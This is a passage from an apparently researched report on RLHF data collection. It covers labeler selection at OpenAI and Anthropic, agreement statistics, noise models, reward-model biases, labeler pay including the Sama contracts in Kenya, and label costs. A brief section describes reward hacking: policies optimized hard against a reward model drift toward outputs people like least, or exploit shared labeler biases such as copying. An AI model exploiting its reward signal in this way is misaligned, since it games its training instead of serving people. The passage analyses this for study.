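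The researchers then looked at the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, without checking whether the workers chose the right replies. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge replies well. Writing was also easier to check than judgment. They vetted people from Upwork in a similarly light way.

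This produced a group of about 30 "select" workers, half from each site, who got the high-priority tasks. The Mechanical Turk half produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, or four to six times as many per person as the Upwork half. Anthropic thought hourly pay on Upwork made it easier to get very high-quality conversations, while pay per task on Mechanical Turk encouraged speed. A larger group on Mechanical Turk mostly did red teaming. The paper doesn't give the size of this larger group, but 115 members answered a survey.

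Although Anthropic screened workers only lightly, it talked to the select workers every day on Slack, where they discussed difficult cases and the workers reported bugs.

The instructions were more detailed than the paper's summary suggests. Bai and colleagues write that they largely let workers use their own intuitions and didn't expect much fact-checking. However, a longer guide linked to the helpfulness task asked workers to fact-check plausible claims and to treat any web link with great suspicion, since the model couldn't use the internet and often invented websites. Workers often preferred replies with nonworking links anyway. They may not have read the guide, which was on a separate page, or may not have thought checking was worth the time.

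### Why Anthropic didn't manage its labelers more closely

Anthropic wanted to test a training method, not decide what "helpful" and "harmless" should mean, so it had less need than OpenAI for labelers who shared its researchers' standards. It also hoped that, for the same effort, a large and varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

The usual checks didn't suit conversations either. OpenAI could give every labeler the same two summaries and compare their choices with a researcher's, but each of Anthropic's workers was having a different conversation. Anthropic tried asking workers to review one another's conversations, but those who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the choice between replies was harder. Selecting for agreement would have favored people who asked easy questions. Anthropic then considered judging workers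 by how well they reviewed others, but these scores didn't match the researchers' impressions of who wrote good conversations.

The tradeoff was less consistent labels. When Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 5 points. They suspect the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the rest of the test data. They don't report how often two workers, or two researchers, agreed, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from differences in taste.

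Still, on those examples the largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' choices did, probably because some of the workers' individual errors had averaged out, as in 2020.

But averaging doesn't remove habits that the workers share. On a separate test that Anthropic's researchers wrote, the reward model chose the right answer 86% of the time, but on three questions it confidently ranked a detailed, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. This fits the workers' preference for replies with invented links.

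### The two projects compared

| | WebGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Upwork, Surge AI | Mechanical Turk, Upwork |
| Workforce | 56 contractors | About 30 select workers, plus a larger group of unstated size |
| Selection | Paid trial, checked by hand | Spot-checks of writing |
| Instruction | Video, detailed document, seven-step procedure | Short instructions, optional longer guide, advice on Slack |
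| Pay | By the hour | By the task on Mechanical Turk, by the hour on Upwork |
| Time per comparison | About 10 minutes | Not reported |
| Comparisons | 21,548 | About 162,000 |
| Researcher–labeler agreement | 74% | About 63% |
| Labeler–labeler agreement | 73% | Not reported |
| Model preferred to human writers | 56% | About 56% |

The matching figures in the last row are a coincidence. WebGPT's figure comes from comparing its answers with those of contractors who used the same browser, while Anthropic's comes from comparing its model with professional writers the company had hired on Upwork. Bai and colleagues warn that many of the writers' questions were "softball questions," and the judges were Anthropic's own crowdworkers. Nobody had the same people compare WebGPT, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, so the results can't show which way of managing labelers was best.

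Anthropic's results show that a lab could train a working assistant without a managed vendor, a screening test based on agreement, or long training for labelers. Its labels were probably noisier as a result, and it collected far more of them.

The projects all relied on a few productive people. Five contractors provided half of WebGPT's data, about 20 workers provided most of Anthropic's early data, and ten labelers had dominated part of OpenAI's 2020 dataset. In each case the researchers checked some of the work themselves and kept the people they liked. A large market helps a lab find such people, but the lab may need only a few dozen.

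Anthropic had already learned that it needed to choose its workers carefully. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports that Mechanical Turk workers given simple instructions preferred a model with 52 billion parameters to one with 13 billion only 55% of the time. The researchers attributed the narrow margin to the workers' limited training and incentive to finish quickly, not to the models being nearly equal.

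### Labels become more valuable than size

In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy more than doubling the number of comparisons did. WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant project both found the opposite. For WebGPT, doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points and doubling the parameters by about 0.4, though the trend with size was noisy. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to Anthropic's helpfulness data in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of each quantity, with a coefficient of 0.015 for comparisons and 0.007 for parameters. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the comparisons adds about 1 point and doubling the parameters about half a point.

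One possible reason is that the models had improved enough for the supply of labels to become the main limit. OpenAI's 2020 reward models had at most 13 billion parameters, compared with 52 billion for Anthropic's and 175 billion for WebGPT's. If so, the model explanation would be right about the early years, and the supply of labels would have started to matter more around 2021. But the tasks also differed, and sourced answers or open-ended conversations may require more examples than summaries do.

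### From founding to a working pipeline

Anthropic says it was founded at the beginning of 2021. By December 2021 it had a chat interface for collecting comparisons, about 6,000 comparisons of its models, and reward models trained on public data, including OpenAI's summary comparisons. Bai and colleagues published their paper on the full RLHF assistant in April 2022, so building it took at most about 15 months from the company's founding. Neither paper gives a date when the pipeline first worked, but the five weeks of collection with RLHF models must have begun by early March 2022.

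OpenAI had taken about three and a half years to get from the 2017 experiments to the first InstructGPT model in January 2021. But Anthropic didn't have to invent the method and could read about OpenAI's mistakes.

Anthropic also had some of the people who had made them. Anthropic (2021) listed "Learning from Human Preferences" among its team's earlier research when it announced its first $124 million in funding that May. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counts Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine others who moved from OpenAI, while Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) puts the others at around 12. Neither article gives the number who had worked on RLHF.

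Of the 31 people named on the 2022 paper, two had co-written OpenAI's early RLHF papers. Dario Amodei was on the 2017 paper and both summarization papers, and Tom Brown was on the 2017 paper and the first summarization paper. Others among the 31 may have helped with those papers without being named. Eight had co-written the GPT-3 paper, so more of the group had experience with large language models than with RLHF.

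Amodei and Brown worked mainly on the reinforcement learning systems and the engineering, while others ran the labeling. Amanda Askell found and trained the first workers, Jackson Kernion led their evaluation and management, and Ben Mann led work on the interface and helped to manage the workers. None of the three had co-written the early RLHF papers. Capable newcomers therefore seem to have been able to learn to manage labelers within a year, at least with experienced colleagues nearby. Anthropic also received outside comments on the 2022 draft from Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, who had all worked on RLHF at OpenAI or DeepMind, and from Jacob Hilton of the WebGPT team.

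Labor doesn't seem to have been the scarce input. If the 30 or so select workers made all 22,000 comparisons in the last phase, each averaged fewer than 150 a week. Anthropic found them on two sites that any lab could have used since before 2017. Anthropic had both a few RLHF veterans and many people who could build large models, so it is harder to tell which group it depended on more.

Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model from early 2022, suggests that labor and a large model were not enough by themselves to lead a team to RLHF. LaMDA was somewhat larger than Anthropic's model, and Google also trained it on human judgments. But as Bai and colleagues note, Google collected ratings of single replies instead of comparisons and didn't use reinforcement learning. That fits the advocacy explanation better than the market one, since Google could have paid for comparisons if its researchers had wanted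 them.

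## How much the labelers agreed, and what disagreement did to training

OpenAI's 2019 labelers agreed less often than later ones partly because they chose among four outputs instead of two. Corrected for chance, agreement among labelers on OpenAI's projects from 2020 onward was a little under halfway between random guessing and perfect agreement. That was enough to train good models, because scattered errors mostly cancel out. Habits that the labelers shared did more damage, and a high agreement rate can hide them.

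### The rates on one scale

Chance-corrected agreement rescales an agreement rate so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

Here p is the agreement rate and c is the rate expected from guessing, which is 1/4 for a choice among four outputs and 1/2 for a choice between two. If two labelers pick the same summary from a set of four 46% of the time, their score is (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.28.

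The table gives corrected agreement for each project, with the published rate in brackets.

| Project | Options | Two labelers | Researcher and labeler | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations, 2019 | 4 | 0.17 (38%) | 0.25 (44%) | 0.49 (62%) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 0.28 (46%) | 0.17 (38%) | 0.48 (61%) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020: whole training set | 2 | 0.44 (72%) | 0.46 (73%) | not reported |
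| Reddit summaries, 2020: one model's pairs | 2 | 0.38 (69%) | 0.54 (77%) | 0.46 (73%) |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 2 | 0.45 (72.6%) | not reported | not reported |
| InstructGPT, held-out labelers | 2 | 0.55 (77.3%) | not reported | not reported |
| WebGPT | 2 | 0.46 (73%) | 0.48 (74%) | not reported |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2 | not reported | 0.26 (63%) | not reported |

InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine answers at once, so the table assumes that OpenAI measured agreement on pairs taken from the rankings.

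The correction doesn't deal with ties, which each project counted in its own way. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, while Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a choice as half an agreement. The method can change the agreement rate substantially. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students in a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's released data. Two students judging the same pair gave the same answer 59% of the time. The rate is 81% if "no preference" counts as agreeing with any answer, and 70% if it counts as half an agreement. Leaving out ties, as Stiennon and colleagues did, gives about 72%, estimated from how often the students chose "no preference."

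Other tasks produce even wider gaps. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas, two human judges gave the same verdict 44% of the time and contradicted each other 10% of the time. Differences of a few points between rows of the table therefore mean little.

### Better labelers or easier questions

Between 2019 and 2020, labelers' corrected agreement on Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 to 0.44, while researchers' agreement barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. If the questions had become easier, the researchers should have agreed more too. This suggests that OpenAI's new hiring and management caused the increase.

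The comparison is imperfect because the 0.44 covers the whole training set, including some fairly easy pairs, while the researchers' 0.46 covers only pairs from one model. On those pairs the labelers scored 0.38, so the gain shrinks from 0.16 to 0.10. The researchers also labeled few examples, so their margins of error, 5 points in 2019 and 4 in 2020, are large enough to hide a change in difficulty of about 0.1.

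The change from four options to two could also have raised the corrected scores. The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly, but a labeler facing four summaries also has more chances to choose a decent second-best. Suppose one summary stands out, and a labeler is five times as likely to choose it as any other. With two options, the labeler picks it 5/6 of the time, and two such labelers agree 72% of the time. With four options, the labeler picks it 5/8 of the time, and agreement is 44%. The corrected score is 0.44 with two options and 0.25 with four, although the labelers are equally good in both cases. The new format could therefore account for the whole rise.

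The same assumption can convert each 2019 rate into the rate one would expect with two options:

| Reddit summaries | 2019, converted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 74% | 69–72% |
| Researcher and labeler | 67% | 73–77% |
| Two researchers | 83% | 73% |

On this reading, the labelers agreed with each other no more in 2020 than in 2019, but the researchers agreed less, so the questions had probably become harder. The labelers still caught up with the researchers under either method of comparison.

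Agreement between the two groups is better evidence of what management achieved, since OpenAI wanted labelers who applied its researchers' standard. If two groups share a standard, only their internal inconsistency should limit how often they agree. For the 2019 summaries, labelers agreed with each other 21 points more often than chance and researchers 36 points more, so the two groups should have agreed about

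$$25 + \sqrt{21 \times 36} \approx 52\%$$

of the time. They managed 38%, give or take 5 points. On the happy continuations the same calculation gives 47%, and the observed rate was 44%. So in 2019 the labelers seem to have shared the researchers' idea of a happy story but not their idea of a good summary. In 2020 the groups agreed on summaries at least as often as their internal consistency would predict.

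This supports the original inference, but the main text of the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues gives 46% where its appendix gives 38%. If 46% is right, the shortfall is only about 6 points, not much more than the margin of error.

### How often one labeler is right

A simple model turns agreement into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose that one output in each pair is better, and that each labeler picks it with probability q, independently of everyone else. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

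$$P(\text{agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

For the 72% agreement in the 2020 training set, q, the chance that each labeler is right, is about 0.83. Two such labelers agree less than 83% of the time because they make their mistakes on different questions.

The model can be tested, because it predicts how much a vote should help. A majority of three labelers is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

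$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) \approx 0.92$$

If a researcher, like a single labeler, is right 83% of the time and the majority of labelers is right 92% of the time, the majority should match the researcher about 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, compared with 72% for a single labeler.

That is a good match, but it doesn't show that the disagreements were mistakes, because the arithmetic is the same whether q is how often a labeler is right or the share of people who prefer the more popular summary. If nobody made mistakes, and on every question 83% of people preferred one summary and 17% the other, two people picked at random would still agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would still match a fourth person 78% of the time.

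On most of the disputed questions, there was probably one summary that most people would have chosen, whether because it was better or because more people shared a taste for it. The three-person vote gained 5 of the predicted 6 points. If everyone had agreed on 44% of the questions and flipped a coin on the rest, two labelers would still have agreed 72% of the time, but a vote would not have helped, because the majority of three coin flips is as random as a single flip.

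### Error, ambiguity or taste

Asking the same person twice helps separate settled preferences from mistakes, since people who were guessing or not paying attention often won't repeat their choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, had ten people repeat some comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were least consistent when they had originally called a reply only slightly better.

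A 68% repeat rate is no higher than the rate at which two different labelers usually agreed on OpenAI's projects. In the noise model, it means each answer has an 80% chance of matching the person's own usual choice. Two people with identical tastes but this much inconsistency would also agree only 68% of the time. The sample is tiny and the task was different, but the result suggests that labelers would still disagree a good deal even if they all wanted the same thing.

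In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't record a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. In PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

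They looked at 44 cases in which someone had given the same text ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 involved no real opinion and that in 14 the person had formed a view on the spot, based on whichever consideration came to mind. Four looked like confusion about the task, and only one like a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common each problem was among all ratings. A 100-point scale also produces inconsistency that wouldn't show up in a choice between two replies, since someone who moves a reply from 60 to 80 may prefer it to the alternative both times.

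Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They expect more trouble with questions of harm, politics or emotional support.

Other work puts more weight on taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. People disagreed about the winner, with at least one strong preference among them, on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair:

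| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than labeler error, but their method can't quite establish this. The text of the replies can't show whether a labeler skimmed them, and two replies can differ in length even when people disagreed for some other reason. The "errors" in the table are the model's errors, which some labelers may have missed. The researchers also disagreed fairly often about the causes, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.6. Still, the table makes it plausible that many labelers who disagreed had noticed the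 same differences and weighed them differently.

Some disagreement between labelers comes from asking them to weigh different qualities in a single judgment. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Presumably, workers giving an overall preference had weighed the two qualities differently, and splitting the question removed the need to weigh them.

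Better questions and more careful labelers can't remove every disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreement about AI answers on mental health to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores would not resolve. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, which a buyer can fix, and as signal if people have to rely on their own beliefs and experience to answer.

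By that definition, much of the disagreement over Reddit summaries was probably noise, because the researchers nearly always agreed after discussing a comparison. InstructGPT's labelers often had to guess what a stranger wanted from a one-line request, so more of their disagreement probably came from ambiguity. Both judgments are uncertain because none of the projects published results from asking its labelers the same questions twice.

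### Scores or comparisons

RLHF teams have mostly used comparisons since 2017, partly because they expected people to be more consistent when choosing than when scoring. OpenAI dropped 1-to-10 ratings in 2019, partly for this reason. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the assumption by having the same students score each of two replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose between them.

Students agreed only slightly more often when they chose directly than when they gave scores. Pairs of students made the same direct choice 59% of the time, while the preferences inferred from each student's two scores matched 54% of the time. After correction for chance, and with partial credit for near misses, agreement was 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for score-based preferences.

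The format did change individual answers. A student's scores agreed with the same student's direct choice only 60% of the time, so switching the format changed the answer about as often as switching the student did. The items that caused the sharpest disagreement overlapped by only about 25% between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that few items remain ambiguous when the question is asked differently. This may be too strong, because only two students judged each item. Whether two particular people disagree on a hard item is partly chance, so the overlap would have been far from complete even if the same items were hard in both formats.

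The study doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to drop ratings. Each student judged only 40 pairs, as coursework, so the drifting standards and careless scoring that had troubled OpenAI were unlikely.

### Learning from single noisy labels

OpenAI usually bought one label per comparison, so about one label in six was wrong if the noise model is right. A reward model can still learn from these labels because it has to predict thousands of choices from features that recur across comparisons, such as whether a summary mentions the writer's question.

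Suppose the main difference in each of 1,000 pairs is that only one summary includes the question, and labelers choose that summary in 830 of them. The training data doesn't mark which of the other 170 labels are mistakes. The reward model's total penalty is smallest when it predicts an 83% preference for the summary with the question in every pair, which means a score gap of about 1.6 in the Bradley-Terry formula. That summary then gets the higher score in all 1,000 pairs, including the 170 where the labeler chose the other one.

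Noise slows this learning. As a rough rule, random errors multiply the value of a set of labels by (2q − 1)², where q is the probability that a label is correct. In the noise model, this factor equals the chance-corrected agreement. At 0.44, 60,000 single labels are worth about 26,000 perfect ones. If OpenAI had instead used those 60,000 judgments to have three people label each of 20,000 pairs, the majority would have been right 92% of the time, but the votes would have been worth only about 14,000 perfect labels. Buying single labels was therefore a sensible way to train a reward model, although it made individual labelers harder to check.

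Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of random errors in the Atari games by having a program give wrong answers at a chosen rate. At 5–10%, the rate they observed among their contractors, errors had little effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Why accuracy figures look low

Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can appear, because the labels researchers hold out from training to test it contain mistakes too. In the noise model, a reward model that always picked the better summary would match only 83% of single labels. Improvements also look smaller than they are. If the reward model went from picking the better summary 80% of the time to 90%, its measured accuracy would rise only from about 70% to 76%.

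The limit on how accurately anyone can predict a labeler's choice is lower if labelers split evenly on some questions. If they split evenly on some and agree unanimously on all the others, the limit falls to their agreement rate, 72%. The true limit is between 72% and 83%, probably toward the upper end, given how much the three-person vote helped.

InstructGPT's reward model was 72.4% accurate, which matched the rate at which its training labelers agreed with each other. By the same reasoning, this was not necessarily a ceiling, and the limit could have been as high as 84%.

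A reward model's scores should also reflect how divided people are. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness reward model was well calibrated: when its scores implied an 80% chance that workers would prefer a reply, they chose that reply about 80% of the time. The model was less accurate when both replies were good, partly because such replies are hard to tell apart and partly because the training data contained few of them.

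A reward model can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong about particular pairs. Its 80% predictions can be correct on average even if they cover some pairs on which everyone agrees and others on which people split evenly. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models failed to distinguish these cases. One model, trained to predict scores on a 5-point scale, scored two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when people agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points apart when people strongly preferred opposite replies. A language model trained against such scores learns to favor one side's preference as if everyone shared it. Zhang and colleagues got better results from a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number.

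### Shared habits do more damage

Suppose labelers choose wrongly on 17% of comparisons, as in the noise model, but the errors are all on pairs where the worse summary copies its sentences from the post, and every labeler picks the copy. More labels wouldn't help, because each new label would repeat the mistake. Agreement between labelers and the reward model's accuracy at predicting their choices, the two usual measures of quality, would both be perfect.

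Reinforcement learning then makes the problem bigger. Copied summaries may be rare in the original model's output, but training reinforces whatever scores well, so the model can learn to copy every time. A mistake that affected 17% of the comparisons can then affect nearly all of the output, which is roughly what happened with OpenAI's 2019 summaries.

The 2020 reward model had a milder bias of this kind, favoring longer summaries more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. Overall it did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

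Inconsistent labelers can also share a bias. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated similar prompts inconsistently also rated them as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from how people use the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent. But if the pattern is real, averaging more ratings from the same people would not remove it. A buyer could not easily screen for inconsistency either, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of it.

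Someone from outside a group of labelers has to judge the same outputs to find a habit the labelers share, as OpenAI's researchers did in 2019 and 2020. Even then, a reward model contains errors that nobody has found. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized models more and more strongly for an earlier reward model's score, labelers at first liked the summaries more, then less. Eventually the summaries that the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

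## What the labelers were paid and what the labels cost

OpenAI never published what it paid its labelers, but one person who worked on InstructGPT later said he earned $15 an hour and up. At $15 an hour, the labels for the 2020 summarization project would have cost between $30,000 and $150,000 in wages. The much lower wages TIME reported from Kenya were for different work, labeling toxic text for a filter. Even on high estimates, the labels cost far less than training GPT-3.

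### What OpenAI's labelers earned

The research papers describe the terms of the work without giving amounts. Stiennon and colleagues mention hourly pay and paid training but no rate. Most of the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey thought their pay was fair.

The best evidence for an actual pay rate comes from Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, whom *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* thanks by name. According to TechSpot's report on his 2023 interview, he earned "$15 per hour and up" from OpenAI, and the work helped him out of homelessness.

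We can only infer that he earned the same in 2021, or that his colleagues did. By the time of the interview, OpenAI had hired over 1,000 remote contractors, so its pay scale may have changed. Many of InstructGPT's labelers came from countries such as Bangladesh and the Philippines, where wages are much lower than in the United States, and OpenAI may have paid them less.

Reported pay for similar work varies widely. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), a researcher whose team had followed hundreds of Mechanical Turk workers for several years put their earnings at around $2 an hour. The journalist Josh Dzieza told NPR Illinois (2023) that one person made about $3 an hour working on chatbots, while others made $30 an hour or more reading chatbot responses. He said that the better-paid work required fluent English and sometimes a specialty, and that much of it had been going to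 the United States. OpenAI's labelers also needed fluent English, so $15 is a more plausible average for them than $3.

### Pay by the task and pay by the hour

Paying labelers per task rewards speed, whether or not they read the text. Suppose a careful comparison of two summaries takes two and a half minutes and pays 50 cents, which works out to $12 an hour. A labeler who picks the longer summary without reading either might take 30 seconds and earn $60 an hour.

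Whether cheating pays then depends on how quickly the buyer notices. If the project offers 100 hours of work, the careful labeler makes $1,200, and the cheat makes as much in 20 hours. A cheat who is caught after more than 20 hours therefore comes out ahead. Even faster detection may not deter someone who can get other work after being fired. This is why it mattered in 2019 that Scale's hidden tests identified bad labelers quickly, and why the labelers who always picked the longest option found it lucrative.

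Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing and makes labelers more willing to do slow extra steps, but slow work costs the buyer more. At $15 an hour, a comparison costs 63 cents if it takes two and a half minutes and $1.25 if it takes five. OpenAI dealt with this in 2020 by setting a minimum speed.

Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers by the task, so slow replies from its models cost them money, which wouldn't have happened with hourly pay. Pay per task may also explain why they made far more comparisons than the hourly workers on Upwork, but Anthropic didn't publish how many hours each group worked.

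### The Sama contracts in Kenya

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described a separate OpenAI project that began in November 2021. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data labelers in Kenya, Uganda and India. About three dozen workers in Kenya, split into three teams, labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

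These workers labeled the kind of harmful content in each passage and did not make preference comparisons. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it later built into ChatGPT to filter out toxic replies. OpenAI said the work also helped it remove toxic material from training data. The InstructGPT paper lists only Upwork and Scale AI as sources of its labelers, so the Kenyan wages are not evidence of what RLHF labelers earned.

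The most junior workers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of about $170 a month. Sama added about $70 a month because the material was explicit, plus commission for accuracy and speed. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama disputed several of the workers' claims:

| | TIME's findings | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
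| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful, and only in groups for some workers | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

The evidence on pay is fairly strong, because Perrigo saw payslips and internal documents and interviewed four workers. Sama would not say which jobs paid near the top of its range. The dispute over workload is harder to settle. A worker has about two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift, and almost eight at 70. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, which takes several minutes to read.

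All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage and called the experience torture. Okinyi, another former worker, later told TheWrap in *He Helped Train ChatGPT* that he had suffered from insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and that his wife had left him. Richard Mathenge, also a former worker, later said publicly that the counselor the workers saw was unqualified.

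OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to the detector. It said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counseling, limited exposure to explicit content, and let workers opt out without penalty.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, enough for 16,000 hours at that rate. Sama ended them eight months early, and OpenAI put their final value at about $150,000.

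The companies and the workers gave different accounts of why the work ended. In February 2022 Sama had also begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said it canceled all its work for OpenAI because the instructions had come to include illegal material. OpenAI said it had never wanted images in that category, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened them. The workers said their managers attributed the cancellation to an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

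In May 2023 Mathenge was one of 150 workers who voted to form an African Content Moderators Union, as Perrigo later reported. In July he and three former colleagues asked Kenya's parliament to investigate the outsourcing of such work.

### Labels and computing in 2017

A footnote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compares the cost of labels with the cost of computing for one Atari game. Training took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU), which came to about $25 at a rate of about $700 a month. The labels took about five hours, which came to about $36 at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

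The $36 is an illustration, since the footnote doesn't give the contractors' actual pay. At $15 an hour, the labels would have cost $75, three times as much as the computing. Even for all seven games and eight robot tasks, the labels would have cost only about $300 at the minimum wage.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that further reducing the number of labels the method needed would gain little. Halving the labels would have saved $18 of the $61 total, or about 30%, and eliminating them would have saved no more than 60%.

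### An estimate for the 2020 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues say only that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours." The total was most plausibly around 5,000 hours, or about four and a half minutes for each of the 64,832 comparisons in the main dataset. A total of 2,000 hours would mean just under two minutes each, which seems too short for reading a post and two summaries and sometimes writing notes. A total of 10,000 hours would mean about nine minutes each, which seems too long because WebGPT's labelers spent ten minutes checking answers against sources, which takes much more work.

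This table multiplies the hours by the range of hourly rates that journalists reported for chatbot work.

| Hourly rate | 2,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $6,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| $15 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| $30 | $60,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |

The middle estimate of $75,000 works out to about $1.16 per comparison and covers only wages for the training set. OpenAI also paid for training recruits, including those it didn't keep, and for the comparisons used to evaluate the finished models. Some suppliers presumably charged a fee on top of wages. Stiennon and colleagues say that ensuring quality took "significant researcher time."

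None of these extra costs is public, so the next table uses round guesses.

| Cost included | Running total |
|---|---|
| 5,000 hours at $15 | $75,000 |
| Half as much again for training, discarded labels and evaluation | $112,500 |
| Suppliers' fees equal to the wages | $225,000 |
| One year of a researcher's time at $300,000 | $525,000 |

In some short training runs in 2019, Scale could throw out more labels than OpenAI used, so the allowance for discarded labels would be too low for runs like those. In 2020, though, OpenAI had reason to keep most of the labels it paid for.

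The guess about fees matters more. If the suppliers charged six to nine times the workers' pay, as Sama did, the $112,500 would become roughly $700,000 to $1 million. That is unlikely, because Sama's price included offices and quality control, while OpenAI trained and checked the labelers itself in 2020.

If these guesses are right, the researcher's time costs more than all the labeling. The paper had nine authors and the labelers needed close management, so a year of one person's time may well be too low an estimate.

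### What the computing cost

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours. At the 2017 team's price of about $1 an hour, that would cost roughly $7,500. The GPUs that labs used for large models in 2020 were faster and more expensive, and at an assumed price of $3 an hour, the training would cost about $23,000.

The middle estimate for wages, $75,000, is about three times the higher estimate for computing. A GPU would have had to cost nearly $10 an hour for the two to be equal. But if labelers earned only $3 an hour and worked 2,000 hours, their wages would have been less than the computing bill, even at the 2017 GPU price.

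The 320 GPU-days cover only the final reinforcement learning run for one model. The team also trained reward models, smaller language models and earlier versions, and it started from models that had already gone through expensive training on ordinary text. If all the project's experiments used ten times as much computing as the final run, they would have cost $230,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The labels therefore probably cost more than the final run, but not necessarily more than all the project's computing.

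### InstructGPT and the cost of GPT-3

For InstructGPT, OpenAI published computing figures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs a million billion operations per second. The figures are for models with 175 billion parameters:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, on ordinary text | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating labelers' example answers | 4.9 | 0.13% |
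| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

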